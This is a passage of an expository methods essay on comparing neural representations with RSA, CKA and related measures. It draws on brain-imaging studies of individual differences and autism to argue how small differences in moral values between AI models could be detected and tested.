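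Noise ceilings based on agreement between people have the same problem, because they count real differences between people as noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that if people compute a feature in incompatible ways, a model could reach the ceiling without computing that feature at all. In their comparison, the easy-feature networks matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched one another, even though the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks. They also cite brain data on language comprehension in which people share a few dimensions, but most of the variance that is repeatable within a person lies outside those dimensions.

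A feature's share of the variance still has consequences. Lampinen and colleagues could flip a network's answers on either feature by pushing its activations in the right direction, and the hard feature needed a smaller push. When they trained new classifiers on a network's activations and both features were highly predictive of the answer, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A weakly represented value might therefore be easier to dislodge and have less influence on what a model learns later.

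### A moral difference worth 2% of the variance

Suppose two models, C and D, read four stories about honesty or deceit, set at home or at the office. Each model has one unit for the setting and one for its rating of how acceptable the act is.

| Story | Pattern in C | Pattern in D |
|---|---|---|
| honesty at home | 7, 1 | 7, 1 |
| deceit at home | 7, −1 | 7, −1 |
| honesty at the office | −7, 1 | −7, −1 |
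| deceit at the office | −7, −1 | −7, 1 |

The two units have variances of 49 and 1, so the moral feature accounts for 2% of the total variance. The models give the same ratings for situations at home, but at the office D rates deceit as good and honesty as bad.

In both models, two stories with the same setting are 2 apart. Stories with different settings are 14 apart if the moral unit has the same value in both, and √200 ≈ 14.14 apart if it doesn't. The reversal at the office only swaps the 14s and the 14.14s, so the two models' distances correlate at 0.9998. If D also reversed the feature at home, its distances would be identical to C's and the correlation would be exactly 1.

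The rank correlation is only 0.5, because ranking gives the step from 14 to 14.14 the same weight as the step from 2 to 14. But the correlation is this low only because nothing else varies. Real stories would also differ in length, topic and tone, and those differences would determine most of the ranks.

Removing the dominant feature is more dependable. If a researcher subtracts each setting's average pattern from the stories in that setting, only the moral unit is left, and the correlation between the two sets of distances falls to −0.5.

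### Centred kernel alignment and its faults

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is probably the most common score for comparing networks. The researcher subtracts each unit's average across the stimuli and then takes the dot product of every pair of patterns, which means multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the results. This gives one table of dot products for each model, K and L, and

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² )

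where the sums run over all pairs of stimuli, including each stimulus paired with itself. Two models score 1 if their tables are proportional.

For C and D, CKA is 38,416/38,432 = 0.9996. A feature's weight in the score depends on the square of its variance, so the moral feature's 2% of the variance counts for only about 0.04% of the score. CKA would still be 0.98 if the other 98% of the variance were spread evenly over 49 features that the models share.

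**Few stimuli and many units push the score up.** A pattern's dot product with itself is always positive, and in a wide layer it tends to be much larger than its dot products with other patterns. Two unrelated models then both have tables with large diagonals, which look alike. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data, which for N stimuli and two layers of P units each comes to

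CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

Plain CKA would give two layers of random numbers, each with 4,096 units, a similarity score of 0.98 on 100 sentences, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.29 on 10,000. Correlations between the units of a real layer lower these figures, but a hundred moral sentences are still far too few for plain CKA.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Plain CKA was high even when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to another, the score fell slightly for brain scans and not at all for magnetic recordings. A debiased version, which leaves out each picture's comparison with itself and adjusts for the centring, was about zero for random and shuffled data, as it should be. It showed a small real resemblance between the networks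 and the brain scans, and none between the networks and the magnetic recordings.

Recording only some of the units causes the opposite error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA then comes out at roughly

true CKA / √( (1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a) (1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b) )

where Q is the number of units recorded in each system and γ is the effective number of dimensions in its activity. With 200 units and 300 dimensions on each side, two perfectly aligned systems would score only 0.40. Their further correction matters for brains, where electrodes reach a small fraction of the neurons. It is unnecessary for a model whose layers researchers can read in full.

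**A few outlying stimuli can determine the score.** Suppose two models each place 100 stimuli at +1 or −1 on a single unit, and the two arrangements are unrelated, so CKA is 0. If one more stimulus sits at 20 on a second unit in both models, CKA rises to 0.94. Murphy and colleagues cite Davari and colleagues, who could change CKA almost at will by shifting a subset of the points, without changing what the network did. A simple precaution is to recompute the score with each stimulus left out in turn.

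### Stimuli that make unlike systems look alike

Debiasing doesn't remove resemblance caused by the stimuli. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found that the similarity matrices of different networks correlate strongly with the similarity of the raw inputs, especially in early layers. Suppose the matrices of two language models each correlate at 0.8 with a matrix of how many words each pair of sentences shares. The two models' matrices would then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if they had nothing else in common.

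The paper proposes using regression to remove the input matrix from both models' matrices before comparing them. The adjusted scores distinguished networks that had learned similar things from random networks in cases where the usual scores failed. For moral sentences, the adjustment could remove too much, because words such as "stole" and "betrayed" carry much of the moral content. It seems safer to vary the wording and the morality of the sentences independently from the start.

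### Do capable models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Their main evidence was that stronger language models agreed more with vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. They measured agreement by mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, they listed the ten most similar items in each model and calculated the fraction that the two lists shared.

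*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested whether wider and deeper models score higher by chance. Its method shuffles the pairing of images and captions a few hundred times and takes as its threshold the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. If a study reports the best match among all pairs of layers, each shuffle must also take its best match, because deeper models offer more chances for a lucky one.

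Across 204 pairs of models, calibration cut the correlation between linear CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on global structure.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not local and global structure. They joined all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on this global measure also remained after calibration and rose with capability. They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if its relative distance differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% mismatch removes about 60% of the credit, only 39%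 of the neighbour score and 35% of the link score remained. As they tightened the requirement further, the rise with capability flattened.

The agreement that remains is also coarse. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million items, and the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62.

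In a further test on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues compared vision models with language models that read detailed captions. Agreement between the two kinds of model was 83–92% as high as agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by RSA. Three directions of activity carried 80% of CKA's weight. The RSA score was highest (0.75) when the researchers kept only those three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they kept all directions. As with C and D, CKA mostly reflected a few strong features on which the models agreed.

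Researchers still dispute whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with vision models levels off among language models that do well on reasoning tests. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) think poor captions partly explain this. The correlation between agreement and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.26 and 0.46 on two datasets with short, noisy captions, but 0.66 on one with detailed captions written by humans. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

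Captions also differ in how much they reflect the individual writer. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to separate a model's response to the scene from its response to one person's description. Raw CKA is then the corrected CKA multiplied by a reliability for each model, much as in the attenuation formula for correlations. On single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher on similarity to a vision model than any of the seven-billion-parameter language models. After the correction, it scored lower than the Pythia family of language models on one of the two datasets.

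Even if capable models converge, they could still have different values. Researchers have established that models agree on coarse structure, such as which pictures show cars. A moral difference like the one between C and D would barely affect that agreement.

Calibration by shuffling also tests only whether two models are related at all, and any two chatbots trained on similar text will pass. To find unusual values, researchers instead need to know how much the scores vary within a reference group, such as copies trained from different seeds.

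### Measures restricted to what a task reads out

Scores that cover all of a network's activity can predict its behaviour poorly. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds on pictures corrupted in sixteen ways. Rank correlations between differences in CKA and differences in performance ranged from −0.15 to 0.16.

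Part of the reason is what the scores imply about decodable information, which Lampinen and colleagues note that Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams have studied. For linear CKA, suppose every stimulus has a random target number, and each model predicts the list of targets, z, by weighting every unit by its covariance with z. The predictions are proportional to Kz and Lz. Averaged over all random targets, their agreement is proportional to Σ K_ij L_ij, the numerator of CKA. CKA therefore measures how well the two models' readouts agree on average across tasks, with strongly represented features counting most. That average can be high even if the readouts don't agree at all on one particular task, such as telling acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. A CKA of exactly 1 does guarantee that these readouts agree on every task, but the models might still use the information in opposite ways.

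In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compare only the activity that helps with a chosen task. For two classes of pictures, say cats and dogs, they find the axis in each system's activity that best separates the classes. A picture's position on that axis, called its decision variable, shows how strongly the system favours one class. They then correlate the two systems' decision variables separately within each class, so that the systems don't score highly just because both can tell cats from dogs. Finally, they correct for unreliability by comparing two halves of each system's units.

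In recordings from two monkeys viewing 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object, Qian and colleagues found a decision variable correlation of 0.57 between the monkeys. The average between monkeys and 43 image networks was 0.29, and it tended to be lower for networks that classified pictures more accurately (its correlation with accuracy was −0.70). Because the study used only two monkeys, the gap is more informative about these animals than about monkeys in general.

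The method suits value differences better than a whole-matrix score does, but it needs three changes:

- **Keep the weak directions.** Qian and colleagues first reduced each system to its 25 strongest directions, because the separating axis is unstable when there are many units and few stimuli. In a language model, that step could throw away the moral feature.
- **Don't refit the axis to the same labels.** If D reversed its moral unit everywhere, an axis fitted to the labels "honest" and "deceitful" would simply point the other way, and the reversal would disappear. A researcher could instead fit the axis on cases where the models' verdicts agree and apply it to the rest. An axis fitted to the home stories gives C and D opposite positions on both office stories.
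- **Check that the model uses the axis.** An axis can separate good acts from bad ones without affecting the model's answers. Pushing the activations along it, as Lampinen and colleagues did, shows whether the verdicts change.

### Choosing a measure for small differences in values

Whole-matrix RSA and debiased CKA are useful for a first look, but two models can score high on either and still differ in their values. RSA is usually the better choice because CKA gives even more weight to the strongest features.

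Choosing the stimuli well probably matters more than choosing the formula. If every act appears in an acceptable and an unacceptable version with the same topic, length and style, a researcher can subtract what the two versions have in common and run RSA on what remains. This subtraction changed the correlation between C and D from 0.9998 to −0.5. A readout like Qian and colleagues', with the changes above, can then show which acts the models place on opposite sides.

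Giving every direction of activity equal weight would be a cruder solution, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that many directions are just noise. In their simplest network, only two directions in the last hidden layer affect behaviour.

Measures of fine structure also need more stimuli. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 pictures, while a version that emphasises close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000. Few sets of moral scenarios are nearly that large. Researchers should therefore check that a difference found only among close neighbours reappears with new scenarios before treating it as a difference in values.

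## Repeated scans of the same person: individual difference or noise

Two people's dissimilarity matrices never agree perfectly. With only one scan of each person, researchers can't tell whether the people differ or the measurements were noisy, so they scan everyone at least twice. If matrices from the same person match each other better than matrices from different people do, some of the similarity structure is individual.

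Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned 20 people on two separate days while they looked at pictures of faces, bodies, places and objects. Some pictures came from the participant's own photo album, and the others were unfamiliar. Charest (2018), in *Tracking object representations in the brain*, sets out the comparison as a table, with everyone's day 1 matrices along one edge and everyone's day 2 matrices along the other. Each cell holds the correlation between two matrices. The 20 cells on the diagonal compare people with themselves, and the other 380 compare different people. The measure of individuality is

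individuation index = average within-person correlation − average between-person correlation

Comparisons between different people also match one person's scan from one day with another person's scan from the other day. Otherwise, anything shared by all the first sessions, such as the order of the pictures, would raise agreement between people but not each person's agreement with themselves.

The similarity structure was stable across days and unique to each person in both early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges, and inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects.

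*The Healthy Brain Network Serial Scanning Initiative* gives an idea of how large such an index can be, though for a different kind of matrix, which records how strongly the activity of each pair of brain regions is correlated. The average correlation was 0.599 between scans of the same person and 0.445 between scans of different people, which gives an index of 0.154.

Fingerprinting, another way to score the same kind of data, counts the people whose two scans are closer to each other than to anyone else's. *Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest* points out that fingerprinting records the same failure whether one other person's scan is closer or many are, while a graded measure called discriminability separates these cases. Fingerprinting also gets harder as more people join a study, so telling two people (or two AI models) apart is a much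 weaker result than picking one out of a hundred.

Individual patterns of brain activity can last for weeks. Colón and Rogers (2026), in *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, trained classifiers to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face, a place or an object. Classifiers trained on a person's first session were right 65.5% of the time on the same person's second session several weeks later. Those trained on other people were right 42.2% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But a classifier depends on which voxels respond, so some of this gap could come from imperfect matching of one brain's anatomy to another's. RSA avoids that problem because it compares only the distances between activity patterns.

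### Does the individual part matter?

A person's brain matrix can be stable and unique for uninteresting reasons, such as the layout of blood vessels in part of the brain. Charest and colleagues therefore had participants arrange the pictures on a screen, with similar ones close together. The distances on the screen gave a matrix of each person's judgements. The researchers then computed a second individuation index, which measured how much better each person's brain matrix matched their own judgements than other people's.

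Inferior temporal cortex predicted the judgements in general, but it predicted what was unique to each person's judgements only when the objects were personally meaningful. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Charest and Kriegeskorte did the work, hoped the method would eventually help describe individual psychiatric patients and track them through therapy.

The personal photographs make the result harder to interpret. Two people's cars differ in appearance as well as in what they mean to their owners, so some of the match between a person's brain responses and their judgements may come from how the pictures look.

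Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, avoided this problem by showing everyone the same 40 pictures, four of each of ten kinds of object, such as apples and staplers. Before the scan, participants arranged the four pictures of each kind by visual similarity. In the scanner, they pressed one button when a picture repeated exactly and another when a different picture of the same kind followed. They confused pictures more often if they had placed them close together. Their errors followed their own arrangements more closely than other people's, so the arrangements reflected real differences in perception.

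Ferko and colleagues analysed scans of 23 people. Every brain region they examined had a similarity structure unique to the person, including regions that did not predict similarity judgements at all. This was an easier test than Charest's, because the repeats were alternate runs within about an hour of scanning, and a person's head position and mood may hardly change in that time. But only two regions, perirhinal cortex and anterolateral entorhinal cortex, predicted people's own judgements reliably better than other people's. Both regions, which lie near the end of the brain's visual pathway, did this even for the pictures that a person found most alike, where people agreed least with one another.

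Inferior temporal cortex showed no such advantage in this study, which fits Charest's result for unfamiliar objects. It seems that individual structure is easy to find in the brain but much more rarely matters for a particular judgement.

### A person's own judgements or the group average

Many studies compare each person's brain activity with judgements averaged across a group, often a group of different people. Levine and Schwarzbach (2021), in *Individualizing Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that averaging discards the information needed to study individual differences. Their main evidence is an earlier study of emotion by Levine and colleagues, in which people's own judgements matched activity in the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, but not in ventral temporal cortex. Averaged judgements showed the opposite pattern. Similarly, Ferko and colleagues found that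 averaged judgements matched early visual cortex and a region that responds to object shape, but did not significantly match the two regions that predicted individual judgements.

The obvious worry is that one person's judgements are noisier than an average. A simple model shows when they are still the better choice. Suppose a person's judgement matrix is the sum of a part that everyone shares, a part that is the person's own, and noise. Scale the total variance to 1, and let s be the variance of the shared part and u that of the individual part. If a brain region contains both parts in the same proportions, then apart from a common factor

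correlation of the region with the person's own judgements = s + u

correlation of the region with a large group's average = s/√s = √s

But s + u is also the correlation between a person's first and repeated judgements, and √s is the correlation between a person's judgements and the group average. So a person's own judgements predict such a region better than the group average does if people agree more with their own repeated judgements than with the average.

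Ferko and colleagues measured both in a separate group of 30 people, who arranged the pictures twice, a week apart. On average, a person's judgements correlated 0.84 with their own repeat and 0.68 with the average of the others. A person's own judgements should therefore predict the region about 24% better than the others' average does (0.84/0.68 ≈ 1.24). Correcting for noise with the attenuation formula gives 0.68/√0.84 ≈ 0.74, and squaring this suggests that the others' average captures about 55% of the stable variance in a person's judgements and that the remaining 45% or so is individual.

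The result could be reversed if people judged carelessly on a subject where they mostly agree. For example, if people's judgements correlated at 0.60 with their own repeats and at 0.75 with the group average, the group average would predict a person's brain better than that person's own judgements would.

Whether the average or the person's own judgements match better also depends on the region. The average always matches better in a region that contains only the shared part, because √s is larger than s, but it is useless in a region that contains only the individual part. This could explain the splits in both studies. If perirhinal cortex had the same mixture as the judgements, its correlation with the average should have been about 81% of its correlation with the person's own judgements. Ferko and colleagues found no significant correlation with the average, so the region may contain relatively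 more of the individual part, but with 23 people they could have missed a weak correlation.

Researchers can use both sets of judgements together. Ferko and colleagues also put both into one regression, which estimates what each set contributes beyond the other, and found similar results.

Levine and Schwarzbach concede that individual judgements may help only a little where people largely agree, as they might about an object's shape. People probably agree less in their moral judgements. *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* measured how 24 people's brains represented hundreds of concepts while they listened to the same stories, and the differences between people were largest in regions that represent social information. This strengthens the case for comparing AI models with individual people on moral questions, not only with an average.

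### Matching the task

Levine and Schwarzbach also recommend that people attend to the same feature in the scanner as when they judge similarity. They cite a study in which four groups each arranged the same images by one feature (background, colour, function or shape), and a fifth group arranged them freely. The free arrangements resembled those based on function, so people seem to use some default when nobody tells them what to compare. Brain activity also depends on the task. When people attended to the behaviour of animals in a video rather than their species, the similarity structure of their brain activity shifted towards behaviour.

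If people judge pictures by how they feel about them but watch them passively in the scanner, the matrix from their judgements and the matrix from their scans may differ even if both are accurate. Levine and Schwarzbach suggest giving people a simple task in the scanner, such as pressing one button for pictures they like and another for pictures they dislike. This takes more scanner time, since each kind of judgement needs its own task.

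The same advice applies to AI models, and it is much easier to follow. A researcher who wants to relate a model's activations to its moral verdicts should record the activations while the model is processing a moral question about the story, not just the story. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) suggests that the exact wording of the question matters less than its subject. It used paraphrases of a question about artistic style or emotion to estimate how the question changes the activations of two models. In most layers, those estimates largely carried over to the original wording and to new inputs.

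### The rule for AI models

A difference between two models should count as real only if it is larger than the differences between repeated measurements of the same model. The repeated measurements should use reworded prompts, different samples of stimuli and neighbouring layers.

A fixed model gives identical activations each time it runs the same input, so repeating the input doesn't test whether a difference between models is more than noise. The within-model correlation will be 1 and the correlation with any other model will be lower, so even a copy of the model with slightly rounded weights would count as a different individual.

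If the data are sampled answers instead of activations, exact repeats vary, but only because of the sampling. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 answers to each of 150 prompts (30 questions in five wordings) from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same question. A researcher who only resampled answers would miss the extra variation due to wording.

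Suppose a researcher compares two models, E and F, on how they arrange a set of moral acts, and finds these correlations:

| What changes between repeats | E with itself | F with itself | E with F | Expected if E and F had the same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Scenarios for each act | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Layer (one layer later) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

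The last column comes from the attenuation formula, which gives √(0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.85 for the first row. As in the brain studies, whatever changes between repeats also changes in the comparisons between E and F, so the first row compares E under one wording with F under another.

E and F differ by more than a change of wording or layer can explain. But new scenarios change each model's structure so much that E matches F about as well as two models with the same structure would (0.67 against 0.68). The difference therefore fails the rule. E and F probably arrange the acts similarly overall but process these particular stories differently. A researcher who had tested only wording would have reported a general difference.

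Each kind of repeat has its own difficulties:

- **Wording.** There is no ideal wording to settle on. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts for models that grade text, and no style of wording consistently raised agreement between models. A change of wording can also affect how far models differ from one another without making any one model's answers more varied. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) changed one word of an open-ended prompt, from "about" to "involving". This modestly increased the variety of 13 models' pooled answers, but there was no comparable change within each model. The study checked this on only one topic.
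- **Scenarios.** Two matrices can be correlated only if their rows match, so the new scenarios have to depict the same acts. A story about a stolen phone can replace one about a stolen bicycle.
- **Layers.** Each layer of a typical language model adds to the output of the layer before it, so neighbouring layers are similar by design. Passing this test is easy, but failing it means that the result depends on the choice of layer.

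*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) used two prompts to check how sensitive models' ratings were to wording, but the second prompt also added instructions, which makes the effect of wording hard to isolate. Two wordings are better than one but still not enough, because they give only one within-model correlation per model and don't show how much it would vary.

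A significance test needs more wordings. Researchers in brain studies can shuffle the names of 20 or more people, but with two models they can only swap the labels E and F within each wording. This gives 2ⁿ/2 distinct arrangements for n wordings. Five wordings give 16 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. Six wordings give 32, which lowers it to about 0.03.

The repeats also mustn't change anything that should affect the model's answer. Sachdeva found that telling a story from another point of view often flips a model's verdict where superficial edits don't. If a researcher counted the new point of view as a rewording, the within-model correlations would fall, which could hide a real difference between models. The researcher should decide before seeing the results which changes are irrelevant. If a company hosts the model, it also helps to run all the repeats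 at about the same time, since the reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind* lost two of its 15 models when their providers retired them partway through.

A difference that passes is stable, but it may not be relevant to the models' judgements. Individual structure was stable in all the brain regions in Ferko's study, yet most of those regions did not predict individual judgements. The next step is to ask both models which acts are most alike, or which they would choose, and check whether each model's activations predict its own answers better than the other's. If they do, the difference is relevant to the models' judgements. It might still be peculiar to these two training runs, which researchers can check by retraining with new seeds.

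## Patients compared with controls

Two people's brains can differ reliably without either person being unusual. Researchers need a reference group to judge whether someone is unusual. Research on how autistic people respond to films shows how much that judgment can depend on which group researchers choose and whether they examine its members individually.

### Five people behind a group difference

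In *Shared and Idiosyncratic Cortical Activation Patterns in Autism*, Hasson, Avidan and colleagues (2009) showed ten minutes of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* to nine autistic men and eight non-autistic viewers. In early visual cortex, the average inter-subject correlation was 0.32 between non-autistic viewers and 0.13 between autistic ones. It was also lower between autistic viewers in every other region the researchers selected.

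Low correlations could come from personal responses to the film or from unrelated activity. Only the personal responses should recur on a second viewing, so four people from each group watched the excerpt again. The autistic viewers' responses matched their own earlier ones even in areas where they didn't match anyone else's, and Hasson and colleagues concluded that autistic responses are idiosyncratic but reliable. They found no region where autistic viewers agreed with one another and non-autistic viewers did not, which counts against a distinctive response shared by autistic people.

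Averaging hid most of the difference. In early visual cortex, the average response of the autistic group correlated at 0.67 with the average response of the other group. We would expect this if everyone shares one response to the film, but it makes up less of each autistic viewer's activity. Then an autistic and a non-autistic viewer should correlate at √(0.13 × 0.32) ≈ 0.204, where 0.13 and 0.32 are the correlations between viewers within the autistic and non-autistic groups. If each person's activity has a variance of 1, the average of n people who correlate at r has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is 0.227 for the nine autistic viewers and 0.405 for the other eight. The two averages should therefore correlate at 0.204/√(0.227 × 0.405) ≈ 0.67.

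Byrge, Dubois and colleagues (2015) scanned 17 autistic adults and 20 controls while they watched an episode of the sitcom *The Office* (*Idiosyncratic Brain Activation Patterns Are Associated with Poor Social Comprehension in Autism*). They divided the cortex into 17 networks. In every network, brain activity was less similar among the autistic viewers than among the controls, and the difference was significant in several.

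This comparison uses a different reference for each group, because it compares autistic people with other autistic people and controls with other controls. Byrge and colleagues therefore picked five controls at random as the same reference group for everyone else, correlated everyone else's responses with theirs, and repeated this for 1,000 random picks. The gap between the groups shrank, and they still differed significantly in only two networks.

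A few unusual people can produce this result because they affect many of the pairs within their group. Suppose two ordinary viewers correlate at 0.30, any pair that includes an unusual viewer correlates at 0.10, and five of the 17 autistic viewers are unusual. The 17 viewers form 136 pairs, and 70 of those pairs include at least one of the five unusual viewers.

| Comparison | Calculation | Average | Gap from the controls' 0.30 |
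|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic viewers with one another | (66 × 0.30 + 70 × 0.10)/136 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Autistic viewers with reference controls | (12 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.10)/17 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Byrge and colleagues then looked at individuals. An outlier detector trained only on controls, a map that placed people with similar responses close together, and a clustering algorithm all picked out the same five autistic people. On the map, these five lay more than five standard deviations from the centre of the controls. Without them, almost no significant difference between the groups remained. Removing extreme scorers narrows any gap, as Byrge and colleagues acknowledge, and the 12 remaining autistic people are too few to rule out a small difference. But the original group result clearly described most of the autistic group poorly.

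The five viewers differed from one another as much as they differed from everyone else. They differed from the other viewers most in the default network, which contributes to understanding other people, and less in early sensory areas.

Everyone who had the time and energy, including four of the five, watched the first half of the episode again. These four people's responses agreed poorly with those from their first viewing, significantly so in two networks. Their responses tended to be least consistent in the networks where the five agreed least with other people. The rest of the autistic group did not differ significantly from the controls in how consistent their responses were.

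This finding and Hasson's could both be right, even though they look like opposites. If about 5 in 17 autistic adults respond unreliably, a random sample of four would include none of them about a quarter of the time.

Byrge and colleagues found little sign that poor data explained the results for the five. Some of the five, but not all, were among the worst participants on nine measures of head motion and scanner faults. The four with usable eye videos kept their eyes open throughout. Three had usable eye-tracking from another episode, and their gaze was normal.

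The five did differ in how well they understood the sitcom. Participants answered 39 questions about a further episode, and the five did especially badly on questions about why characters acted as they did. They had less trouble with what characters thought or felt. Only three of the five had taken this test at first. Byrge and colleagues predicted that the other two would also score low, and they did when tested about two years after the scan. Across all participants, understanding of motives correlated at 0.79 with similarity to the reference group. Without the five, the correlation was 0.30 and not significant. The link therefore depends on very few people, though the successful prediction makes a chance result less likely.

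Byrge and colleagues suggest that the episode either failed to engage these people's higher networks or engaged them in an unusual way. A fixed but unusual interpretation should have produced similar activity on the second viewing, so a failure to engage the networks seems more likely. But someone puzzled by a character's motives may come up with a different theory on each viewing.

### How much has replicated

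In *Reduced inter-subject functional connectivity during movies in autism*, Lin, Albantakis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same group differences in two countries. The German sample had 22 autistic adults and 25 controls, and the Finnish one had 18 and 19, all men. Both samples watched short clips from Hollywood films, with the sound off in Germany and on in Finland. The researchers correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of a different region in another person's, for all 37,128 pairs of regions.

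They tested each of these links by shuffling group labels:

1. Calculate the real difference between the groups.
2. Reassign the labels "autistic" and "control" to people at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, which shows how large a difference arises when the labels mean nothing.
4. Call the real difference significant if it is more extreme than 95% of the shuffled ones.

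The permutation test has to shuffle people rather than pairs of people. Twenty controls form 190 pairs, but each person appears in 19 of them, so one restless person lowers 19 scores. An ordinary t-test would treat the 190 scores as independent and overstate the evidence. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of blind and sighted people, used permutation for this reason.

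Of 37,128 links, 3,500 differed significantly in the German sample and 3,058 in the Finnish sample. Lin and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so chance alone would produce about 1,856 significant differences (5%) in each sample. The actual counts are about 1.9 and 1.6 times that.

Of the links that differed between patients and controls in the German sample, 16% (about 560) also differed in the Finnish sample. If the significant links in the two samples were unrelated, the overlap would be at most 3,058/37,128, or about 8%, so the German links replicated at about twice the chance rate. The sizes of the group differences correlated at only 0.156 across the two samples, so the differences in one account for about 2% of the variance in the other.

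Lin and colleagues report that the overlap is significant (p < 0.001), but their test shuffled the order of the brain regions, not the labels of the people. This test is probably too lenient. Films drive visual areas strongly in nearly everyone, so the links between those areas rise and fall together. If each autistic group happened to include a few sleepy viewers, many of the same visual links would be weaker in both countries. A stricter test would shuffle the group labels within each country and count the overlapping links each time.

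The same dependence makes 1,856 an unreliable benchmark for a single sample, because it is an average and any one shuffle could produce far more or far fewer false positives. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* shows how to measure this variation directly. It randomly splits scans of 26 mice into two equal groups 10,000 times and tests for differences between the groups each time. Since the split is arbitrary, any difference it finds is a false positive.

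The wider literature is mixed. *Naturalistic stimuli in neuroimaging studies of autism spectrum disorder* (Ntoumanis and Papadelis, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, eight of which measured inter-subject correlation. Six found it lower in autism, and one found it lower in some parts of a film but higher in others. The eighth, by Mangnus and colleagues, found that autistic viewers resembled one another more than controls did in two brain regions. A study by Turner and colleagues found lower correlations in regions involved in thinking about other minds, but no significant link between those correlations and performance on tests of social inference.

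Part of the confusion comes from which group autistic people are compared with. Ntoumanis and Papadelis stress that similarity to controls and similarity within the autistic group measure different things. Autistic people who respond differently from controls might all do so in the same way, whereas low similarity within the group means that they differ from one another.

The review's conclusion that autistic responses are "not noisy but differently organized" seems too strong. It relies on two studies with repeat viewings, one of which, Hasson's, had four autistic people. The review also discusses Byrge's study without mentioning that the people who drove its result were unreliable.

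### When one group varies more

Shuffling labels assumes that, if the labels mean nothing, the two groups have the same spread as well as the same average. *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex* notes that people who became blind early often vary more than sighted controls, which breaks this assumption. This weakness also matters for studies of autism and comparisons of AI models.

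Suppose autistic people vary more than controls but have the same average. A shuffling test of the averages will then give too many false positives if the autistic group is smaller than the control group, and too few if it is larger. The study of blind people instead used sign-flipping, which reverses the signs of randomly chosen individuals' deviations. Sign-flipping requires those deviations to be symmetric, but they can be larger in one group than in the other. Making the groups equal in size also helps.

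### Testing one individual against a small group

A researcher who suspects one AI model of having unusual values can't get strong evidence from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels. With one suspect and eight reference models, there are only nine ways to assign the label "suspect", so the p-value can't fall below 1/9, or about 0.11.

Neuropsychologists have the same problem with rare patients. Liu, Granovetter and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex*, studied five people from whom surgeons had removed part of one side of the brain in childhood to treat epilepsy. They compared each patient separately with 25 controls, using Crawford's modified t-test:

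t = (x − mean) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

Here x is the individual's score, and the mean and the standard deviation s come from the n controls. The result has n − 1 degrees of freedom.

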